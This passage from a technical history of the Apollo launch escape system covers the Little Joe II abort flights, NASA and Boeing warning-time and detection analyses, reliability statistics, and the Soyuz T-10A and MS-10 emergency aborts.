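The mistake made the test harder than planned, because the early pitch-up produced a dynamic pressure above the design value. NASA judged the conditions "more than adequate" to verify an abort in that region. This was partly luck, since an error in the other direction might have produced a milder abort that succeeded without testing what the engineers needed to know. The error came from the equipment and procedures around the test, not from the escape hardware.

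The canards opened 11.1 seconds after the abort began. The assembly tumbled four times before it settled with the heat shield forward, and during the first tumble the air tore away the soft lower part of the protective cover. Pressure switches started the landing sequence at about 23,500 feet, all the parachutes opened, and the capsule landed at the planned speed.

The flight met all its objectives except the one for the cover, which was too weak for the conditions. For a crew, the damage would have been less serious than losing a motor or a parachute, but the cover was needed, among other things, to keep soot off the windows. Its failure also depended on how the parts interacted. The canards turned the capsule as intended, and the turn exposed the cover to loads it could not withstand.

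### A-003, the test that became an emergency

The fourth flight was supposed to be the highest. Engineers wanted to test whether the canards could still turn the capsule near the upper limit of their range, where the air is very thin. Three of the Little Joe II's six Algol motors were to light at launch and the other three about 40 seconds later. Ground controllers would then start the abort by radio, according to NASA's press kit for the flight (1965).

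On May 19, 1965, a control surface on one of the booster's fins malfunctioned within 2.5 seconds of liftoff, and the rocket began to roll about its long axis. The roll grew faster, and the structure began to break up about 24 seconds into the flight, before the second set of motors could light. About two seconds later, at 12,400 feet, the escape motor pulled the capsule away from the rocket, which was rolling at about 335 degrees per second, almost one full turn every second.

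The table compares the plan, as given in the press kit and NASA's summary report, with what happened in flight. Most of the times for the actual flight come from Drew Ex Machina.

| Event | Plan | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | 89 seconds, about 120,000 feet | 26.3 seconds, 12,400 feet |
| Canards open | 100 seconds | 37.3 seconds |
| Tower jettisoned | 300 seconds | 40.4 seconds |
| Drogue parachutes | 302 seconds | 42.4 seconds |
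| Highest point | About 175,000 feet | About 20,000 feet |
| Landing | 547 seconds, 110 miles away | 303 seconds, 3.4 miles away |

In both columns, a timer opened the canards 11 seconds after the abort. On the planned flight, the sequencer would have kept the tower attached until the capsule had fallen to about 21,000 feet above the range. On the real flight, the capsule never climbed that high, so the sequencer jettisoned the tower about three seconds after the canards opened, much sooner than planned. The sequencer's fixed rules were written for every altitude, so they worked in an abort that nobody had planned for that day.

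The canards failed to turn the heat shield to the front. When they opened, the assembly was still rolling at about 260 degrees per second, and they could not overcome the spin, which held it steady with the tower pointing forward. The drogue parachutes therefore opened behind a capsule that was spinning nose first, but both inflated and steadied it for the main parachutes.

In simulations after the flight, engineers confirmed that canards have no useful effect at such a high roll rate. They also found that canards would work at 20 degrees per second, the roll limit at which the Saturn's detection system would start an abort. The canards therefore depended on the detection system acting promptly. If an abort came late, the rocket could already be rolling too fast for working canards to help, and the later parts of the escape sequence would have to compensate.

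The published times for A-003 allow a rough estimate of when its roll rate passed 20 degrees per second. If the rate grew evenly from the moment the fin malfunctioned until it reached 335 degrees per second, it passed 20 degrees per second about 4 seconds after liftoff. But a stuck fin pushes harder as dynamic pressure builds, so the roll rate probably grew slowly at first. If the push grew with the square of the time since liftoff, the rate passed 20 degrees per second at about 10 seconds. On either assumption, a Saturn-style rate trigger would have started the abort at least 14 seconds before the booster broke up.

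A simple calculation suggests that the roll was survivable. The outward acceleration in a spin is *ω*²*r*, where *ω* is the rate of turn in radians per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 335 degrees per second, it is about 3.5 g at one meter and half that at half a meter. A crew would have felt this in addition to the push from the escape motor, and the combination would have been unpleasant but brief.

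#### What triggered the abort

The abort was automatic. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, says an "abort-sensing system" fired the escape rocket, and Drew Ex Machina also calls the activation automatic. Neither identifies the sensor, and NASA's summary report does not state what triggered the abort.

The timing suggests that the booster's breakup triggered the abort. The abort came 1.9 seconds after the structure began to fail, whereas a trigger set for excessive roll should have fired many seconds earlier. A circuit may have started the abort when the breakup cut its wires, like the relays on the Saturn that relied on a steady current. The press kit lists "break-wire systems" among the flight's instruments, but only as a source of measurements, so this mechanism is a guess.

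*Chariots for Apollo* adds that the rocket was still on course when it broke apart. A controller watching only its path across the range would have had little reason to stop it. Apollo's planners left fast failures like this to the automatic circuits and the crew.

#### The argument over the cover

At a readiness review two weeks before the flight, several participants had doubted that the protective cover would hold. It fitted poorly, and engineers had cut large openings in it for pressure measurements. According to Apollo Explorer's chronology, the structures engineers wanted to leave it alone. They argued that the cover on A-002 had also fitted poorly and had withstood greater dynamic pressure than they expected the A-003 cover to face.

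This was not a strong argument, because the soft part of A-002's cover had torn away and the comparison assumed that A-003 would go as planned. A-003's dynamic pressure actually peaked at about 3.5 times the planned value, according to Drew Ex Machina. Even so, the soft part of A-003's cover stayed intact until the tower came off, when a piece of it briefly clung to the capsule. The hard upper part stayed whole until it hit the ground.

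Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, acknowledged that the flight had missed its "prime objectives" but said that the escape system had "proved its mettle in an actual emergency". He seems right on both points. Engineers had designed the other tests around failures they could imagine, but they had not planned the failure in this one.

### Pad Abort Test 2 and the question of weight

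By the middle of 1965, the escape system had gained canards and a cover since the first pad test, and both it and the spacecraft had become heavier. On June 29, NASA repeated the pad test with the current design, using the boilerplate from A-002 after a refit that brought its mass and other characteristics closer to those of an early production capsule.

The escape and pitch control motors lit together, and the canards turned the capsule as planned. A moderate roll developed at liftoff because the assembly was not quite symmetrical, but it did no harm. The capsule rose to 9,258 feet above sea level, roughly a mile above the pad and about 650 feet higher than predicted. It landed about 7,600 feet away, 2,000 feet or so farther than planned. One of the steel cables for the small pilot parachutes had a kink, but the parachutes worked.

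Engineers had also mounted four glass samples where the capsule's windows would be. After the test, none had soot on it, but three had an oily film. NASA did not expect the film to significantly impair the crew's view of the horizon or the ground, which they would need to orient themselves during an abort.

This flight was the closest NASA came to testing the escape system with a full-weight capsule. Apollo Explorer lists measuring the system's performance with a "control weight command module" among the flight's objectives. A control weight was a figure that managers set for part of a spacecraft and held its designers to. It was not necessarily the weight of the heaviest capsule that might fly, so "a test at the control weight" describes the flight better than "a test at maximum weight".

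A-003 was the heaviest launch of the series, at about 177,000 pounds, but the booster made up more than four-fifths of that. According to the press kits, its capsule weighed about 11,000 pounds and A-002's weighed 10,000. NASA lists the capsule that carried crews at 13,000 pounds. Because the escape motor's thrust is fixed, a lighter capsule gets away faster than a crewed one would. The thrust is about eight times the combined weight of the tower and a 10,000-pound capsule, compared with seven times for a 13,000-pound capsule.

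### A-004 and the deliberate tumble

The last test, on January 20, 1966, was the first to use a production-type spacecraft. NASA wanted to know whether the escape system could recover from a violent tumble while its motor was still firing, and whether the capsule would hold together when its structure was loaded to the design limit.

A stable escape would not have answered either question, so the engineers changed the center of gravity and the direction of the escape motor's thrust to ensure that the assembly would tumble. They also had the Little Joe II, with four Algol and five Recruit motors, pitch up shortly before the abort. Ground controllers sent the pitch-up command when telemetry showed that the vehicle had reached the right altitude and speed, and the abort followed automatically 2.9 seconds later.

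The assembly tumbled immediately, reaching 160 degrees per second in both pitch and yaw and 70 degrees per second in roll. It turned over about four times before the canards brought the heat shield to the front. The capsule peaked at 78,180 feet, higher than in any other test, and landed about 21 miles from the pad. Together with A-003, the flight suggests that the canards could handle an end-over-end tumble much better than a fast spin about the long axis.

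The loads stayed within the design limits and close to the predictions, but the difference in air pressure across the capsule's wall, which particularly interested the engineers, fell short of the value they wanted. NASA still counted every objective as satisfied, which was generous given that half the purpose of the flight was to load the structure to its limit.

### The half of the system that the tests left out

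None of the six tests could check the Saturn's emergency detection system from sensor to escape rocket, because its switches and voting circuits were on the Saturn and no test used a Saturn.

A timer most likely explains the 2.9-second delay in A-004. NASA calls this "the planned abort", and the sequence closely matches the plan for A-002, in which a timer started the abort about two seconds after the ground commanded a pitch-up. NASA's account also uses the word "automatically", which could mean that a detection system sensed the pitch-up and responded to it, but even then the sensor was not part of a Saturn.

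One component of the detection system, the sensor in the nose cone, did fly on A-002 and A-003. According to the press kits, engineers used it only to analyze the trajectory after each flight.

Of the four parts of an abort layer, the tests covered action and the safe state thoroughly but left out sensing and decision. They began when an abort signal reached the capsule. A-003 is a partial exception because equipment on that vehicle detected a real failure and acted on it, but different equipment would protect a crew.

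NASA tested other parts of the system on Saturn launches. In May 1964 a Saturn I carried a boilerplate spacecraft toward orbit and dropped its escape tower with the jettison motor. In September another used the backup method, firing the escape and pitch control motors. Apollo Explorer's chronology marks both as successes. The first Saturn IB, in February 1966, flew with part of the detection system. Apollo 4 carried the detection system in open loop, so it could sense trouble but not start an abort, and Apollo 6 carried it in closed loop, which allowed it to start one.

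Neither flight produced an automatic abort. A closed-loop flight without an abort is some evidence against false aborts, since the system could have fired by mistake and did not. It is almost no evidence about missed aborts, because there was no emergency that should have triggered the system. NASA could have gotten that evidence in flight only by wrecking a Saturn on purpose or by fitting its sensors and voting circuits to a cheaper booster and making that one fail. The evidence had to come from ground tests with simulated emergencies instead.

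The division was reasonable because engineers could simulate a sensor signal on the ground much more easily than a capsule tumbling near the speed of sound. But no flight included both real sensors detecting a real failure and the real rocket responding. Engineers had to find any mismatch between the two halves, such as a trigger that acted too late for the canards, through analysis, as they did after A-003.

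### Two ways to score the series

All six capsules came down in a condition that a crew could have survived. *Little Joe II*, an encyclopedia article on the booster, says the same of the booster's four flights. It also lists minor faults that the flights exposed in the devices that open the parachutes in stages, the mountings for the parachute mortars, and the cutters for the cable between the capsule and the service module. Engineers corrected all of these before anybody flew. Survivability is partly a judgment, since the test capsules carried no crew to examine, but even the worst landing, on two parachutes, was not much harder than a normal one.

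Three of the six tests passed by the stricter standard of meeting every stated objective. These were both pad tests and A-004, according to NASA's own assessment. A-001 failed because of its parachute, A-002 because of its cover, and A-003 because it never reached the altitude it was meant to test. An even stricter assessment could also fail A-004 because of the missing pressure load.

Drew Ex Machina counts A-003 as having met all its objectives, which is hard to reconcile with what happened. The first two objectives were to test the escape system near the upper limit of the canards and to turn the capsule heat shield first, and the flight did neither.

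The first score better indicates whether the escape hardware could save a crew, and the second better indicates how much of their plan the engineers had checked. The two scores differ most for A-003, which gave stronger evidence than any planned test that the hardware could survive a real failure. But A-003 didn't answer the question it was originally meant to answer, and neither of the two later flights addressed that question. No test went above 100,000 feet, where the crew would have had to turn the capsule with its own thrusters. NASA relied on calculations and tests of individual components for that part of the climb.

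Engineers benefited from finding a chafing parachute strap and a weak cover while the capsules were empty. Because the later flights tested improved parts under new conditions, the six flights were not six trials of the same machine, which limits what anyone can calculate from them.

| Test | Date | What started the abort | What went wrong | All objectives met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad Abort Test 1 | November 7, 1963 | Ground command | Less stable than predicted under power | Yes |
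| A-001 | May 13, 1964 | Ground command | Booster touched the capsule; one main parachute lost | No |
| A-002 | December 8, 1964 | Pitch-up on ground command, then a timer | Pitch-up 2.4 seconds early; soft cover torn away | No |
| A-003 | May 19, 1965 | Automatic, after the booster began to break up | Booster out of control; canards ineffective; planned altitude missed | No |
| Pad Abort Test 2 | June 29, 1965 | Planned start on the pad | Moderate roll; kinked parachute cable | Yes |
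| A-004 | January 20, 1966 | Pitch-up on ground command, then probably a timer | One pressure load below the value wanted | Yes |

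## How much warning and reliability the calculations support

The six flights showed only what the escape hardware did after an abort signal reached the capsule, so engineers had to calculate how early that signal had to come and how often the whole layer would save a crew.

### The warning a capsule needs before an explosion

NASA's *Warning Time Required by the Apollo Spacecraft to Successfully Abort* (1966), a study by the engineer Charles Teixeira, calculates how long before an explosion an abort must start for the capsule to survive the blast. Teixeira did the calculation separately for each of the three stages of the Saturn V and the two stages of the smaller Saturn IB, at 5,000-foot intervals from the launch pad to 60,000 feet.

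He began with the size of the explosion, which engineers express as an equivalent weight of TNT. He used 10 percent of the propellant's weight for the first stages, which burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, and 60 percent for the upper stages, which burned liquid hydrogen. He doubled the result for an explosion on the pad, because the ground reflects the lower half of the blast into the upper half.

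A computer program then flew the capsule away from the booster. Teixeira picked a moment for the explosion and calculated when the shock wave would catch the capsule and how far from the explosion that would happen. The distance matters because a shock wave weakens as it spreads. He doubled the shock's peak pressure, since a sudden blow strains a structure about twice as much as a steady push of the same size, and added the pressure of the air rushing past. If *p* is the air's pressure on the capsule and Δ*p* is the shock's peak pressure, the capsule was safe as long as

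*p* + 2Δ*p* ≤ 6.1 pounds per square inch.

If the air already pressed on the capsule with 2.1 pounds per square inch, for example, it could withstand a shock of 2.0.

The limit of 6.1 was the strength of the cabin's outer heat shield. A stronger shock could bend the shield near the joint where the parachute cover comes off. The cover might then jam, and the crew could survive the explosion but die at landing.

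Teixeira tried several explosion times, found the earliest safe one, and added 0.20 seconds for the escape system to react. The sum is the required warning time, counted from the start of the abort.

| Exploding stage | Longest warning time required |
|---|---|
| Saturn V first stage | 3.30 seconds |
| Saturn V second stage | 5.88 seconds |
| Saturn V third stage | 3.50 seconds |
| Saturn IB first stage | 2.68 seconds |
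| Saturn IB second stage | 3.31 seconds |

The first stages needed the most warning on the pad, where their tanks were full and the ground reinforced the blast. The upper stages needed the most at roughly 20,000 to 30,000 feet, where drag slowed the capsule's escape. Higher up, the capsule soon flew faster than sound and could stay ahead of the shock wave until the wave weakened. The Saturn V's second stage stands out because it carried so much hydrogen and oxygen. Teixeira thought the first stage was more likely to fail at these altitudes, since only its engines were running.

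He also tested whether better hardware would help. Raising the capsule's pressure limit from 6.1 to 15 pounds per square inch would have saved only 0.55 seconds at 25,000 feet. An escape motor with 50 percent more thrust would have helped between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, but hardly at all on the pad. Even halving the assumed size of the explosion made little difference below 30,000 feet.

Scaling explains part of this. The distance at which a blast has a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, so halving the energy shortens that distance by about a fifth. An accelerating capsule is moving fastest over that last fifth, so the shorter distance cuts the escape time by only about a tenth. The practical way to gain a second was to start the abort a second earlier, which required the detection system to give earlier warning.

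### What the warning times leave out

Teixeira considered only the pressure of the blast, which he could calculate. He left out the fireball because the capsule would be exposed to it briefly and could tolerate high temperatures. He also left out flying fragments, which he called "highly problematical". A capsule with 3.30 seconds of warning would therefore have escaped the shock wave from the first stage, but a piece of the booster might still have hit it.

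Engineers generally believed that his TNT percentages were too high, which would make the required times too long. But he also assumed that the capsule weighed 11,000 pounds, while NASA lists 13,000 for the one that carried crews. A rough calculation from thrust and weight suggests that the heavier capsule would have needed about 6 percent more time on the pad.

He also tilted the escape motor's thrust by 1.80 degrees, while NASA's description of the finished motor gives about 2.75. Four months later, *Preliminary Launch Abort Analysis for Manned Apollo S-V Missions* (Weber, 1967) did not thoroughly analyze tower aborts because their paths were highly sensitive to this angle, which was still very preliminary. The hundredths of a second in the table therefore mean little.

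One exploding stage may also set off the next. Teixeira gives the example of a Saturn IB at 10,000 feet, where the capsule needs 2.00 seconds of warning for a first-stage explosion and 2.60 seconds for a second-stage explosion. If the first stage explodes 2.25 seconds after the abort starts, the capsule is safe from that blast. But if the second stage explodes less than 0.35 seconds later, the second blast exceeds the capsule's limit.

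Teixeira found the delay between two such explosions extremely difficult to estimate. The problem could be worse on the Saturn V. At the altitude where the second stage required 5.88 seconds of warning, the first stage required no more than 3.30. An abort that only just escaped the first stage's blast would have needed the second stage, directly above that blast, to stay intact for at least another 2.58 seconds.

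### Failures that gave too little warning

Boeing's engineers simulated malfunctions to study how much warning a failing Saturn would give. Boeing's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Emergency Detection System Analysis, SA-504* (1969), which covers the rocket that launched Apollo 9, puts the chance of losing the vehicle through a first-stage malfunction at 2,600 in a million and the chance of losing the crew at 350 in a million. An abort would therefore save the crew in about 87 percent of the cases in which the vehicle was lost.

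Boeing counted a crew as lost whenever the booster would give less warning than the capsule required. The analysis pessimistically assumes that the booster explodes as soon as it exceeds its structural limits or hits the launch tower. But it also seems to assume that the escape hardware works, so the 87 percent covers only detection and warning.

In some of the simulated failures, the structure exceeded its limits within half a second of the abort, and Boeing stated that the recommended abort limits did not guarantee a safe escape. Part of the danger came from the abort itself, because shutting down the engines could trigger the explosion that the crew were trying to escape. Running engines compress the rocket, and shutting them down increases the tension in its structure, which can pull the rocket apart if it is already bending.

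Boeing counted every catastrophic engine failure as a loss of the crew because of the loads it would put on the spacecraft. Boeing's *Saturn V AS-507 Launch Vehicle Operational Abort and Malfunctioned Flight Analysis* (1969), on the rocket that launched Apollo 12, puts this risk at 61 in a million. Otherwise, it finds that a crew might be lost only during short periods of first-stage flight, after the loss of one engine, an engine swinging hard over, or a steering signal stuck at its maximum.

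### Failures the sensors would not notice

Other failures developed slowly enough for the crew to escape but did not show up on the instruments. If a steering mechanism on the second stage pushed its engine fully inward, the rocket would stay under control, but the engine compartment could overheat and catch fire or explode. No onboard abort limit covered this. The rocket would briefly roll slightly faster than usual, but Boeing judged that the crew might not notice, and they could not tell from the roll whether the engine had moved inward or outward. Boeing recommended only one abort cue, a command from the ground.

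*Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, describes a similar gap found years earlier. A mid-1962 study concluded that the detection system proposed for the Saturn I would not catch every failure in time. The system would measure the rocket's attitude and how fast it was turning. If the first stage's engine number 1 failed, the rocket could drift sideways into the launch tower without triggering the system.

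A safety panel considered stretching a sensing wire along the tower and tracking the rocket by radio, but chose television cameras and human observers. In a November 1962 trial, flame and dust hid the rocket from the cameras as it climbed past the tower, and on later flights the glare burned holes in a camera tube. By 1965 the panel had settled on four black-and-white cameras, two of them pointed down between the tower and the rocket from 72 meters up. Observers with telescopes, some of them astronauts, stood around the launch site and could speak directly to the control room.

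This improved detection but made the decision slower. The launch director had to assess the reports and light the abort lamp in the capsule, and then the crew had to start the escape. NASA's launch officials had wanted the director to be able to command an abort during the first ten seconds. The astronauts objected that the director might choose a bad moment for them or the spacecraft, and they won the argument.

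More sensitive abort limits would have detected some failures earlier but also triggered many false aborts. Boeing estimated that if a single first-stage engine lost thrust, the vehicle would be lost only 2.3 percent of the time. Aborting after every such failure would have produced about 42 unnecessary aborts for each necessary one.

Boeing distinguished false aborts on a healthy rocket from false aborts after a real malfunction that the rocket could survive. Setting the abort limits above the readings of an ordinary flight prevented the first kind. Preventing the second kind required engineers to know which malfunctions the rocket could survive. In simulations, for instance, an engine failure before 50 seconds pushed the nose cone pressure reading past its abort limit, but the rocket recovered every time. Boeing therefore advised against using that reading as an abort cue for these early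 failures.

### What six successes prove

Boeing's analysis says little about whether the escape hardware would work, and the obvious evidence for that is six survivable landings in six tests. Suppose that the tests were equivalent trials, that each was independent of the others, and that the hardware had the same chance *R* of working each time. The chance of six successes in a row is then *R*⁶. Statisticians commonly find a lower bound by asking which value of *R* would make the observed record a 5 percent event:

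*R*⁶ = 0.05, so *R* = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61.

If the escape system's true reliability were below about 61 percent, the chance of six straight successes would be less than one in twenty. Six successes alone therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the reliability is at least about 61 percent. This figure is a lower bound, not the rate at which the system worked.

The same reasoning gives the number of successes needed to support a higher reliability, provided that no trial fails.

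| Reliability to show with 95 percent confidence | Successes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 |
| 98 percent | 149 |
| 99 percent | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 |

The 98 percent line matches a requirement in *MIL-S-18471G(AS)*, a US military specification for aircraft escape systems, that an automated escape have at least a 0.98 probability of working as required. The six Apollo test flights took more than two years, and at that pace 299 flights would have taken over a century.

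The lower bound also depends on what counts as a success. If a flight had to meet all its objectives, only three of the six succeeded, and the bound falls to about 15 percent. That definition would be a poor measure of crew survival, but an engineer has to choose a definition before calculating the bound, and preferably before the tests.

The six tests were not equivalent trials. The hardware changed between flights, so the early successes are only partly evidence about the version that crews used. The conditions also differed, and some were harsher than most real aborts would have been. A successful escape from a violent tumble is better evidence that the system would work in a calm abort than a second calm success would be, but the formula gives both the same weight.

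The engineers also chose the test conditions, so the tests clearly did not resemble a random sample of the emergencies a failing Saturn would have produced. The 61 percent therefore does not apply to real emergencies, and is useful mainly as a warning against reading too much into six successes.

### What component tests and margins add

Engineers can test a motor far more often than they can fly a whole escape system. *Qualification Evaluation of the Tower Jettison Motor for the Apollo Spacecraft Program* (Lee, 1971) describes environmental tests and static firings, in which the motor burns while fixed to a stand. *Qualification Evaluation of the Pitch Control Motor* (Lee and Cota, 1967) describes the same two kinds of test for the smaller motor.

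Such tests can provide as much statistical evidence as flights, under certain conditions. Suppose engineers fire 50 copies of each of three motors and none fails. If the motors' reliabilities are *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃, the chance of that record is

*R*₁⁵⁰ × *R*₂⁵⁰ × *R*₃⁵⁰ = (*R*₁*R*₂*R*₃)⁵⁰.

The product in parentheses is the chance that all three motors work in one abort. Its lower bound is 0.05^(1/50), or about 94 percent. Fifty successful flights would give the same bound for the motors, so firing each motor separately loses no information as long as the motors fail independently and behave on the stand as they do in flight.

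These tests don't show how the parts affect each other. The parachute strap that failed on A-001 and the cover that tore on A-002 could each have passed when tested alone. Although there were only six flights, they were valuable because they tested the parts together.

The choice of which results to count can matter as much as the number of tests. NASA had reasonable grounds for leaving out the jettison motor's three slow ignitions, and a slow ignition is not a complete failure. But counting just one of them as a failure would raise the number of trials needed to show 99 percent reliability from 299 to 473.

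In some firings of the jettison motor, engineers simulated a failed igniter cartridge to check that the motor would still light. Such tests examine margin, which is how much worse conditions can get before the equipment stops working. According to NASA, Apollo's qualification tests as a whole allowed for storage, transport, ground testing and the equivalent of two missions. Engineers adjusted the tests' vibration levels after measuring the real launch environment on the first uncrewed flights.

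A margin of strength over load can make failure very unlikely without hundreds of trials. Suppose the load on a part averages 100 units and the part's strength averages 120, each with a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a bell curve, the load exceeds the strength about 8 percent of the time. Raising the average strength to 150 cuts this to about 2 in 10,000.

That small number depends on the far ends of the two curves, where engineers have the least data. It is also valid only if they know the load. Extra strength in a parachute strap gives little protection if the strap is rubbing against a metal edge that nobody considered.

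According to *Trends in Human Spaceflight*, Apollo and the earlier crewed spacecraft relied heavily on test margins and *dissimilar redundancy*, meaning backups that work differently from the main equipment. Probabilistic studies came with later programs, such as the Space Shuttle, although Apollo did have numerical goals.

### Apollo's reliability targets

NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives the goals for a Moon landing as a 0.90 probability of completing the mission and a 0.999 probability of bringing the crew home. NASA and its contractors turned the mission goal into targets for the stages and spacecraft, then divided those targets among the subsystems of each. When the reliability office combined the targets, it got only 0.73 for mission success and 0.96 for crew safety, which implied 40 lost crews in 1,000 missions instead of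 the one that the goal allowed.

These figures were targets, not measurements, and were sometimes inconsistent. The contractor for the Saturn V's first stage reached its target of 0.95 by assigning each of the five engines a reliability of 0.999, but the engine contract specified only 0.99. With that value, the stage's calculated reliability is 0.907, according to the NASA report.

The same report assigns the launch escape system a crew-safety target of 0.99996 and the emergency detection system one of 0.999999. The first target describes the escape system's share of the crew's risk over a whole mission. Most missions would never need the escape system, so the target does not mean one failure in 25,000 emergencies.

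The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a safety function does not work when needed, and it is the measure that matters in an emergency. If one launch in 50 requires an escape, and the target covers only failures to work in such an emergency, then the allowed risk of 0.00004 per mission equals 0.02 × (1 − *R*). This gives an *R* of 0.998, or one failure in 500 emergencies, which is still demanding but allows a failure rate 50 times higher than the per-mission figure.

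NASA did not use these shares in its own calculation of crew safety because, with any abort layer, a death can result from failures in two subsystems. One subsystem might fail harmlessly and lead the crew to abort, and a second might then fail during the abort and kill them. The crew would have survived if either failure had not happened, so the risk does not belong to either subsystem alone. NASA's analysts therefore divided the mission into 27 phases and calculated the risk for the entire system, including the chance in each phase that a failure would leave an abort possible.

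### Combining the parts

The same approach works for a simplified launch. Adams, in *Reliability Allocation, Fault Tree Method*, shows how NASA combines failures in a diagram: if two things must both go wrong to cause a loss, and they are independent, their probabilities multiply. A crew dies in a booster failure only if the escape also fails. A false abort on a healthy booster can kill them too. The total risk per launch is approximately

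risk = *F* × (1 − *C* × *W* × *R*) + *S* × *D*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | Chance of a booster failure that endangers the crew | 0.02 |
| *C* | Chance that the layer detects it | 0.9 |
| *W* | Chance of sufficient warning, given detection | 0.9 |
| *R* | Chance that the escape works, given sufficient warning | 0.99 |
| *S* | Chance of a false abort | 0.001 |
| *D* | Chance that a false abort kills the crew | 0.05 |

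The values are illustrative, although the first is plausible. Ryan (2023), in *The Difficulties with Replacing Crew Launch Abort Systems with Designed Reliability*, counts three aborts in 147 crewed launches of the Russian Soyuz rocket, or about 2 percent. The product of *C* and *W* is 0.81, somewhat below the 0.87 that Boeing's figures imply for the Saturn V's first stage.

With these values, the escape succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 80 percent, of booster failures. The remaining 20 percent contribute 0.00396 to the risk, and false aborts add 0.00005. The total is about 0.0040, or one lost crew in 250 launches. The next table changes one or two values at a time.

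| Case | Risk per launch |
|---|---|
| No escape system | 0.02000 |
| Values above | 0.00401 |
| Perfect escape hardware (*R* = 1) | 0.00385 |
| Better detection (*C* = 0.99) | 0.00241 |
| More sufficient warnings (*W* = 0.99) | 0.00241 |
| Both *C* and *W* at 0.99 | 0.00064 |
| Escape hardware at the six-test bound (*R* = 0.61) | 0.01017 |

A perfect escape rocket lowers the risk by only 4 percent, because the hardware was already the most dependable part of the chain. Raising detection from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it by 40 percent. The hardware tests were still necessary, as the last line shows. If engineers had known only that the escape worked at least 61 percent of the time, they could not have ruled out a risk two and a half times as high. Component tests and margins gave them reason to expect much higher reliability, and once *R* was near 0.99, further work on the motors could lower the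 risk only slightly.

The formula can also be used to calculate how many false aborts a more sensitive trigger could cause before it made the crew less safe. Improving *C* from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the crew's risk of death by about 0.0016 per launch. If each false abort carried a 5 percent chance of death, the crew would still be safer even if the new trigger raised the rate of false aborts from one launch in 1,000 to as many as one in 31. At that rate, the program would lose about 3 percent of its missions to false aborts, so its managers might well choose a less sensitive trigger than the crew's safety alone would favor.

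With the other values fixed, the escape system saves more crews than its false aborts kill only if the booster fails more than about once in 16,000 launches. A very reliable machine therefore needs an abort layer that almost never fires by mistake.

These multiplications simplify real failures, in which the terms affect one another. Requiring clearer evidence before triggering an abort reduces false aborts but leaves less warning. A late abort can also make the escape less likely to work, as in the A-003 test, when the rocket was already rolling too fast for the canards.

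An average detection rate also may not show which failures the sensors miss. A rate of 0.9 might mean that they miss one in ten failures of every kind, in which case more reliable sensors would help. It might instead mean that they always detect nine kinds of failure and never detect a tenth, such as the second-stage engine overheating without exceeding any onboard limit. Engineers would then need to measure something new, because more copies of the same sensors would still miss that failure.

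## What real emergencies, false firings and later tests add

No Apollo crew used the escape system, so evidence from real emergencies has to come from other spacecraft. In several of these emergencies, a booster failed without warning, and a sensor or a person had to detect the failure before any escape motor could fire. The Apollo tests hardly covered detection. Other escape systems have also fired unintentionally, and one such firing led to three deaths.

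### The Soyuz pad fire of 1983

Soyuz is a Soviet, now Russian, crew spacecraft that launches on a rocket of the same name. Like Apollo, it carries its escape motor on a tower above the crew. On the night of September 26, 1983, cosmonauts Vladimir Titov and Gennady Strekalov were waiting for launch at Baikonur, in what is now Kazakhstan. About 90 seconds before liftoff, a faulty valve let nitrogen into an empty fuel pump, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz T-10A The First Crewed On-Pad Abort* (2019). The pump spun too fast and broke, and leaking kerosene caught fire.

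The launch director, Alexei Shumilin, detected the emergency himself when he saw the flames through a periscope in his bunker. By then the fire had burned through the cables that carried the abort command, and the cosmonauts had no way to fire the escape motor themselves.

That left a radio link, which *'We Were Swearing!' Thirty Years Since Russia's Brush With Disaster* (Evans, 2013) describes. Two operators sat in separate rooms more than 20 miles from the pad. Each needed a code word from both Shumilin and the rocket's technical leader, and the operators then had to press their buttons within five seconds of each other.

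About ten seconds passed between the first sight of the fire and the abort command. The escape motor fired 1.2 seconds later, and the rocket toppled and exploded three or four seconds after that. People therefore used about ten of the roughly 15 available seconds to make the decision and pass it on. The motor pulled the cosmonauts away at 14 to 17 g. They landed about four kilometers from the pad after a flight of five minutes and 13 seconds, badly bruised but not seriously injured.

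The Soviet designers required two operators so that nobody could send an abort command by accident. Both had to agree, so either one could have blocked the escape by being slow. The fire was a common-cause failure because it both created the emergency and destroyed the main path for the abort command. The radio link worked because it did not depend on the burned cables.

In Apollo, by contrast, the commander could start an abort from his couch. Once the automatic system was armed, a broken connection to the booster would have led toward an abort instead of blocking one.

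### Soyuz MS-10 and the gap after the tower leaves

On October 11, 2018, Aleksei Ovchinin and Nick Hague launched toward the International Space Station on Soyuz MS-10. About two minutes into the flight, the rocket's four side boosters are supposed to fall away from the central core. As each one leaves, a sensor opens a valve near its top, and the escaping oxygen pushes the booster clear. On MS-10 one valve stayed shut, so its booster slid down the core and ruptured a fuel tank.

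The European Space Agency (ESA, 2018) reported that a Russian state commission had confirmed a damaged separation sensor as the cause of the Soyuz MS-10 launch failure. The sensor's rod was bent by nearly seven degrees, according to Zak's *Soyuz MS-10 makes emergency landing after a launch failure*. CBS News reported in *Russians blame Soyuz launch abort on "deformed" sensor* that the head of the investigation blamed the rocket's final assembly but did not say how the rod had been bent.

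This time both the detection and the escape command were automatic. Instruments detected that the rocket had swung more than seven degrees off course, and the spacecraft's computer shut the rocket down and commanded the escape. Bergin (2018), in *Soyuz MS-10 abort caused by sensor failure at booster separation*, puts the command at 121.57 seconds after launch, 3.77 seconds after the boosters began to separate. The capsule pulled free 0.05 seconds later. The crew felt about 6.7 g and landed after nearly 20 minutes. Doctors found both men in excellent condition.

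The escape tower played no part, because the rocket had dropped it on schedule about seven seconds earlier. Four smaller solid-fuel motors on the *fairing*, the shell around the spacecraft, carried out the escape instead. The original Soyuz had no immediate means of escape between the loss of the tower and the loss of the fairing, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Emergency Escape Socket*. Engineers added the fairing motors when they redesigned the system for the later Soyuz T. They rehearsed this kind of escape by lifting a test vehicle to 2.5 kilometers and separating the spacecraft section there.

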